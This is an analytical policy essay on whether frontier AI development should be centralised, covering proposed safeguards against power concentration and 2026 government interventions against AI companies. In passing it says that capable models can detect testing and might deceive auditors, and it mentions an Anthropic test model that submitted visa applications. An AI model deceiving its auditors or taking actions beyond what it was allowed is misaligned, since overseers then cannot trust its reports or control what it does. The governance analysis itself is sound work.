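### What supporters of central control can reply

Supporters of central control can answer that a handful of company heads already hold this kind of power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case where AGI improves itself so fast that whoever builds it first becomes, in effect, a world government. Nobody has designed or tested company boards for political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or stop obeying it. Even a board that kept control would represent the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society.

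The same note concedes that a private company is less likely than a government project to become a world government. The company's own government can watch it and, if necessary, take it over by force, but no stronger domestic authority can do the same to a national project. This favours leaving AI with companies that a government can stop, provided the government notices in time. The note predicts that the government would then take over, but hastily and without involving other countries.

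*AGI and World Government* therefore prefers a project that several democracies set up in advance, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It supports a coalition of democracies rather than a worldwide vote, partly because 64 per cent of respondents to a survey in 24 countries approved of government by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent, which is still high for an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid a dictatorship. *AGI and World Government* claims only that the extreme case makes such a project more desirable, not that it would be best overall.

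Supporters can also say that a legislature can require things of a public body that companies don't have to do, such as opening its records to inspectors. But a legislature can impose duties on companies too, so it would be unfair to compare today's lightly regulated companies with a government project whose safeguards all worked.

### Whether the safeguards would hold

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes detailed safeguards for an American project, mainly to prevent accidents and misuse. It leaves the danger of concentrated power outside its scope. Hadshar and Davidson suggest safeguards against that danger, but they have seen no plan they consider nearly robust enough. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it had become very powerful.

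One proposal would divide authority by having Congress create a civilian board of technical experts that could forbid the project to train a larger model or to use a new one for its own research. The most consequential steps would need a supermajority. If the board had five members and required four votes, any two members could block one. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, the AI board would make binding decisions.

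Courts would have to enforce the AI board's decisions, and courts depend on officials to carry out their orders. Dividing the keys to the weights among several parties, as in the international design described earlier, might be a longer-lasting safeguard because each keyholder could withhold its key without going to court. It would fail if one party secretly obtained a complete copy of the weights. The board would judge only whether a system was technically safe, leaving its strategic uses to others. A system that reliably obeyed its commander could pass that test, and its obedience would make it useful to a commander who planned to seize power.

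The paper also recommends planning how to stop a power grab by people inside the project, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The army could stop a rebellious group of researchers, at least while it was stronger than their AI systems, but it would be a poor safeguard against a president who commanded both the army and the project.

Rules could also limit what the project does. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting its right to make money, pay for advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Prosecutors could enforce these limits fairly well at first, because payments leave records. Developers could train other rules into the models themselves. These would restrain a model's users much better than its owners, because by default the project's governing board would have the final say over the rules and could change them.

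*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also proposes capping how much AI can speed up research, because if research went 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. The board would approve the limits. They could keep the project from outpacing its overseers, but the overseers would have to enforce them early, while they could still follow the work.

Outside auditors could tell Congress and the public what the project was doing. The paper suggests a special inspector general with AI expertise. Inspectors general can demand documents and report to Congress, but they can't stop a programme. Presidents can also remove them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require tests by accredited private auditors or public evaluators. Some models can tell when someone is testing them, so a very capable system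 might deceive its auditors. Auditors who needed the project's own AI to understand its records would be relying on the system they were checking.

In late 2026 the US government had no such independent overseer. Its new task force on AI reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) adds that the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, and that it is not a research laboratory. The task force is therefore not a single project, but because it reports to the president, it would be a weak check on a president who wanted to create one.

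Giving other organisations weaker versions of the project's models would leave them some means of resistance. Hadshar and Davidson would let many companies adapt the models and sell access to them. They also suggest requiring a developer far in the lead to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.) The same requirement could apply to a single project. A regulator would have to enforce each sale, but buyers would keep the weights they already had even if the project later stopped selling them, whereas the project could cut off API access at any time.

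Sold weights would therefore be the safeguard most likely to survive if the project turned against its overseers, but they would soon be out of date. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the version on sale would be a year behind the best. If automated research then made progress ten times as fast, that version would be only about five weeks behind, but the gap in capability would be just as large. Wide access would also give thieves more chances to steal a model, which is one of the dangers a single project is supposed to reduce.

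Employees who report wrongdoing need protection from retaliation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a channel like one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. The employee would stay anonymous and could have a representative speak for them. Courts would enforce a ban on retaliation, but it is unclear whether existing law covers people who use such channels. Contractors also have to show a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a catastrophe that has never happened. The paper suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Even a better law would do little if the laboratory were so automated that only the wrongdoers understood its work.

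An expiry date would force the members of a project to reconsider its powers. *AGI and World Government* suggests a binding agreement to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as Intelsat's members did. Each country's share of the votes would stay fixed until then, so that no country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The members would have to enforce the deadline themselves, and if the project could keep operating until they agreed on new terms, its strongest member would gain by delaying. A better rule would end the project's right to use the computers at the deadline unless the members renewed it.

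The deadline would also have to come before the project could ignore it without consequences. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else held it back. At that pace, a five-year term might be far too long.

Most of these safeguards work best while the overseers are still stronger than the project. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest an alternative to a single project, in which several developers would need a central body's approval to train much more capable systems. The body could still abuse its power to refuse, but it wouldn't own the models, so its staff would have far fewer means of seizing power.

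### What evidence should change a reader's mind

Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. Many of these correspond to things that people could observe.

| Question | Evidence for one project | Evidence for several |
|---|---|---|
| **Can companies protect their weights?** | Spies steal them despite strict government standards | Several companies keep out government hackers who test their defences |
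| **Can regulation slow a race?** | Companies cut back on safety despite binding rules | Companies obey binding rules while they compete |
| **Would China speed up?** | China lacks the chips to do so | China merges its labs after an American merger |
| **Can outsiders restrain a project?** | A board blocks a step the president wants, and the project obeys | Officials dismiss the board or go around it |
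| **Will one developer dominate anyway?** | One company moves far ahead of the rest | Several companies stay close together |

Hadshar and Davidson don't think rising costs will necessarily leave only one developer. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could share the revenue and both cover their costs.

Some of the evidence would come too late to help. For example, nobody can see how China reacts to an American merger until the merger has happened. A project's obedience to a board is also hard to interpret, because the project might comply only until it is strong enough to refuse. Governments could test companies' security much sooner and at little risk.

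They could also collect better data on how fast automated research would accelerate. Chan and colleagues describe this with a number, r, that compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. If r is below 1, progress gradually fades even after full automation, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are very uncertain, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back. Better estimates would need figures from companies on how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. If r is below 1, overseers would have more time to notice and repair a failing safeguard. If it is close to 1.9, they might have only months, which would make relying on either a single government project or one dominant company more dangerous.

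## How control was exercised in 2026

No government brought frontier AI development into a single project in 2026, so the safeguards for one remained untested, but companies and the US government did use smaller powers. Two companies decided who could use their strongest models, the Pentagon cut off a supplier that set conditions, and the Commerce Department forced two models offline. In the autumn, the White House tried to coordinate the companies and reach an understanding with China.

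### Companies restrict their own models

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing. A restricted release lets defenders repair their software before attackers get a similar tool. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk under its own safety framework. According to Axios, OpenAI limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

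Neither company needed a law or anyone's permission, because each held the weights. Their staff also knew the models better than outsiders did. But an organisation that Anthropic left out could complain only to Anthropic. A bank outside such a scheme has to wait while a competitor in the scheme repairs its own software. A company that draws up the list can also favour its largest customers without outsiders noticing.

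Such a restriction also binds only the company that adopts it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made its own jump in cyber skill in the same month as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic couldn't control how long any head start it gave defenders would last.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over what Claude could be used for. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on "all lawful uses" of Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

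On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued the formal finding four days later, writing that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Because the announcement came first, the finding may have served mainly to justify a decision already made.

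The Pentagon argues that armed forces can't rely on a tool whose maker decides which lawful missions it will carry out. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic replies that it stated its limits openly, which is very different from sabotage, and that the Pentagon was retaliating for the company's public statements about AI safety.

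Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can be a risk under the law** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What the law covers** | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions or other manipulation |
| **Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech?** | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks had failed |
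| **Result** | Set the label aside | Upheld the label, 2–1 |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the split. Katsas held that the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", so training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now brand any contractor that honestly enforced a condition officials disliked. National Law Review adds that even a software provider that can cut off customers for not paying might qualify.

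The disagreement about retaliation is largely a question of fact, so the wording doesn't explain it. In California, Judge Rita Lin found "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the D.C. finding inconsistent with hers and notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

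Specialists could have helped by finding out which military tasks Claude refused and how much each refusal mattered. Hegseth chose a "clean break" instead of reviewing each system that used Claude, and the D.C. judges accepted this because a review would have been slow, costly and uncertain. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a weaker reason for a ban so broad that lawyers can't tell whether it covers a contractor's accounting software.

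Anthropic says the Pentagon's security risk label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The D.C. judges noted that its reported valuation had nevertheless risen above $900 billion. The ruling leaves other parts of the federal government free to use Anthropic's products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings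 that had favoured the executive. These cases offer some support for his prediction, but assessing it also requires knowing how many such rulings the court let stand.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter suspending access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including US residents and its own staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic, as The Free Press Journal explains, had no reliable way to identify foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute, logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m.

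According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government had apparently acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known, and that other models on sale, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic also suspected that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. The company had an obvious interest in saying this, but testers could have checked its main claim by giving the same code to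 its model and GPT-5.5.

The US government already had people who knew Fable 5. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the government, Britain's AI institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. It is unclear whether anyone consulted the American testers before sending the letter.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the most likely authority is a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but they had never used one as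 broadly as this.

An export control was also a poor fit for the reported problem. An American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can, and some of the employees the order locked out may have been able to fix the flaw.

The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to CNA. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). These promises are general, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the danger had gone or had never been large. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable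 5, although Executive Order 14409 had stated four weeks earlier that it authorised no mandatory licence.

Two departments had now acted against Anthropic for nearly opposite reasons. The Pentagon objected that Claude's restrictions were too firm, and the Commerce Department apparently thought they weren't firm enough. The complaints were compatible because they concerned different restrictions. But Anthropic could have satisfied either department without satisfying the other, so even a government under one president did not act as a single centre of control.

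### Who picks the customers

OpenAI faced a milder intervention. At the government's request, it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". Fable 5 was still offline at the time, so OpenAI had reason to doubt that the request was optional.

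Altman's distinction between testing a model for safety and choosing its first customers is useful. A test result applies to every customer, but choosing customers requires judging each one, and early access is worth money. Officials can reply that the same skill helps both attackers and defenders, so vetting users may be the only safe way to give anyone early access. Anthropic made the same kind of choice in Project Glasswing. But a customer Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI, whereas a customer the government rejects may face the same officials at every American developer.

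### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September does not regulate their choice of customers and relies on them to check themselves. By early December, the companies had told the White House when they would meet their main promises, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The first deadline, for internal teams and outside auditors, was still a few weeks away.

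Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has four leaders. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists them as Clayton, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them heads the government's centre for testing AI models. The Force is also supposed to hear from consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

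The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started its 120-day period, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The period ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. Specialists therefore have a formal advisory role in the work.

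The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". No new laws were discussed at the meeting, so any punishment would have to come from existing ones. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate such cases and handle dealings with the Super Intelligence Force, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

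Michael is building the system through which companies will report breaches and jailbreaks, so Anthropic would have to report its failures to a senior official of the department it is suing. Aviation regulators have long found that people report mistakes more readily to a body that won't use the reports against them. The Pentagon will struggle to give Anthropic that assurance.

### An understanding with China

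In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. In mid-November the channel still wasn't operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both governments' accounts. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not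 take major military action by itself. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which sounds more like a proposal than a settled rule.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. A promise to keep people in charge of major attacks also changes little if both armies already meant to do so, and it doesn't limit anyone's training runs. The race continued, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its chip controls days before the summit. A working incident channel would probably give each government more confidence in the other's restraint than the guardrails would.

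### Speed and competence

The Commerce Department took less than five hours to cut off access to a model that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people used. No legislature or citizens' panel could have acted that quickly. The order worked only because Anthropic had kept the model's weights private. LBC reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud unit to cut off all users in all regions.

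Officials can also defend acting before they were sure. Under the earlier rule for blocking a model, p > B/(B + H), even a small chance of danger (p) can justify a short suspension, because the cost of blocking (B) is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 days offline cost users and Anthropic $1 billion and that the jailbreak could lead to $50 billion of damage. Then

p > 1/(1 + 50), or about 2 per cent

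would be enough to justify the suspension. But the harm, H, should include only the damage that attackers couldn't do without Fable 5. If GPT-5.5 gave them the same help, as Anthropic claimed, H was close to zero and the order achieved almost nothing. Whether the order was competent therefore depends largely on a comparison between two models. Specialists could have made it before the letter went out, or within a few days of it, and 18 days is a long time to wait for the answer.

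### Favouritism and accountability

Both binding actions against a developer hit Anthropic, which had criticised the administration, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. The pattern alone is weak evidence, because two targets picked at random from the three leading developers would be the same company one time in three. Anthropic was also the first of the three to work on classified networks, so it had more chances to clash with the Pentagon. The limits on GPT-5.6 count against the idea that officials simply preferred OpenAI. Judge Lin's finding is much stronger evidence of retaliation, because it rests on the record of what officials said and did. But it concerns only the Pentagon's label, and the D.C. judges disagreed with the finding.

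Outsiders know most about the decision that went to court. Hegseth had to make written findings, and two courts reviewed them in public. This process still gave only limited protection. The D.C. judges excused the lack of a hearing before the label took effect, partly because consulting Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The California ruling came almost six months after his finding, when the 180 days for removing Claude had nearly run out.

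The June order ended too soon for that kind of review. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the officials who had suspended them, and a smaller company might have had less to offer. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could keep most of the speed if it let officials suspend a model at once but required them to give reasons to a judge within, say, three days. The judge would need independent technical advice to avoid having to rely on the company's engineers and the government's.

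### What so few cases can't show

No specialist body had binding power over a frontier model in 2026. Officials may have issued the June order without enough technical advice, but a board of specialists would not necessarily have done better. It might have been slower, or made the same mistake for different reasons.

All the American interventions also came from one administration within a few months and mostly concerned one company, so it is impossible to tell from them which effects came from central command and which from the habits of the people who exercised it. A different president might have published the June order, and a more hostile one might have kept it in force.

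As with earlier technologies, nobody can see what the restrictions prevented. And if officials asked a company to delay a model and it agreed without complaint, the public might never hear of the request, so the known cases probably overstate how often such requests end in conflict.

Some of the missing evidence should come from the first board reviews under the accord, which are due about two weeks before the Force's 120 days end. Each company is largely reviewing itself, so a published report of a failure that was then corrected would be better evidence that the accord works than six reports of full compliance.
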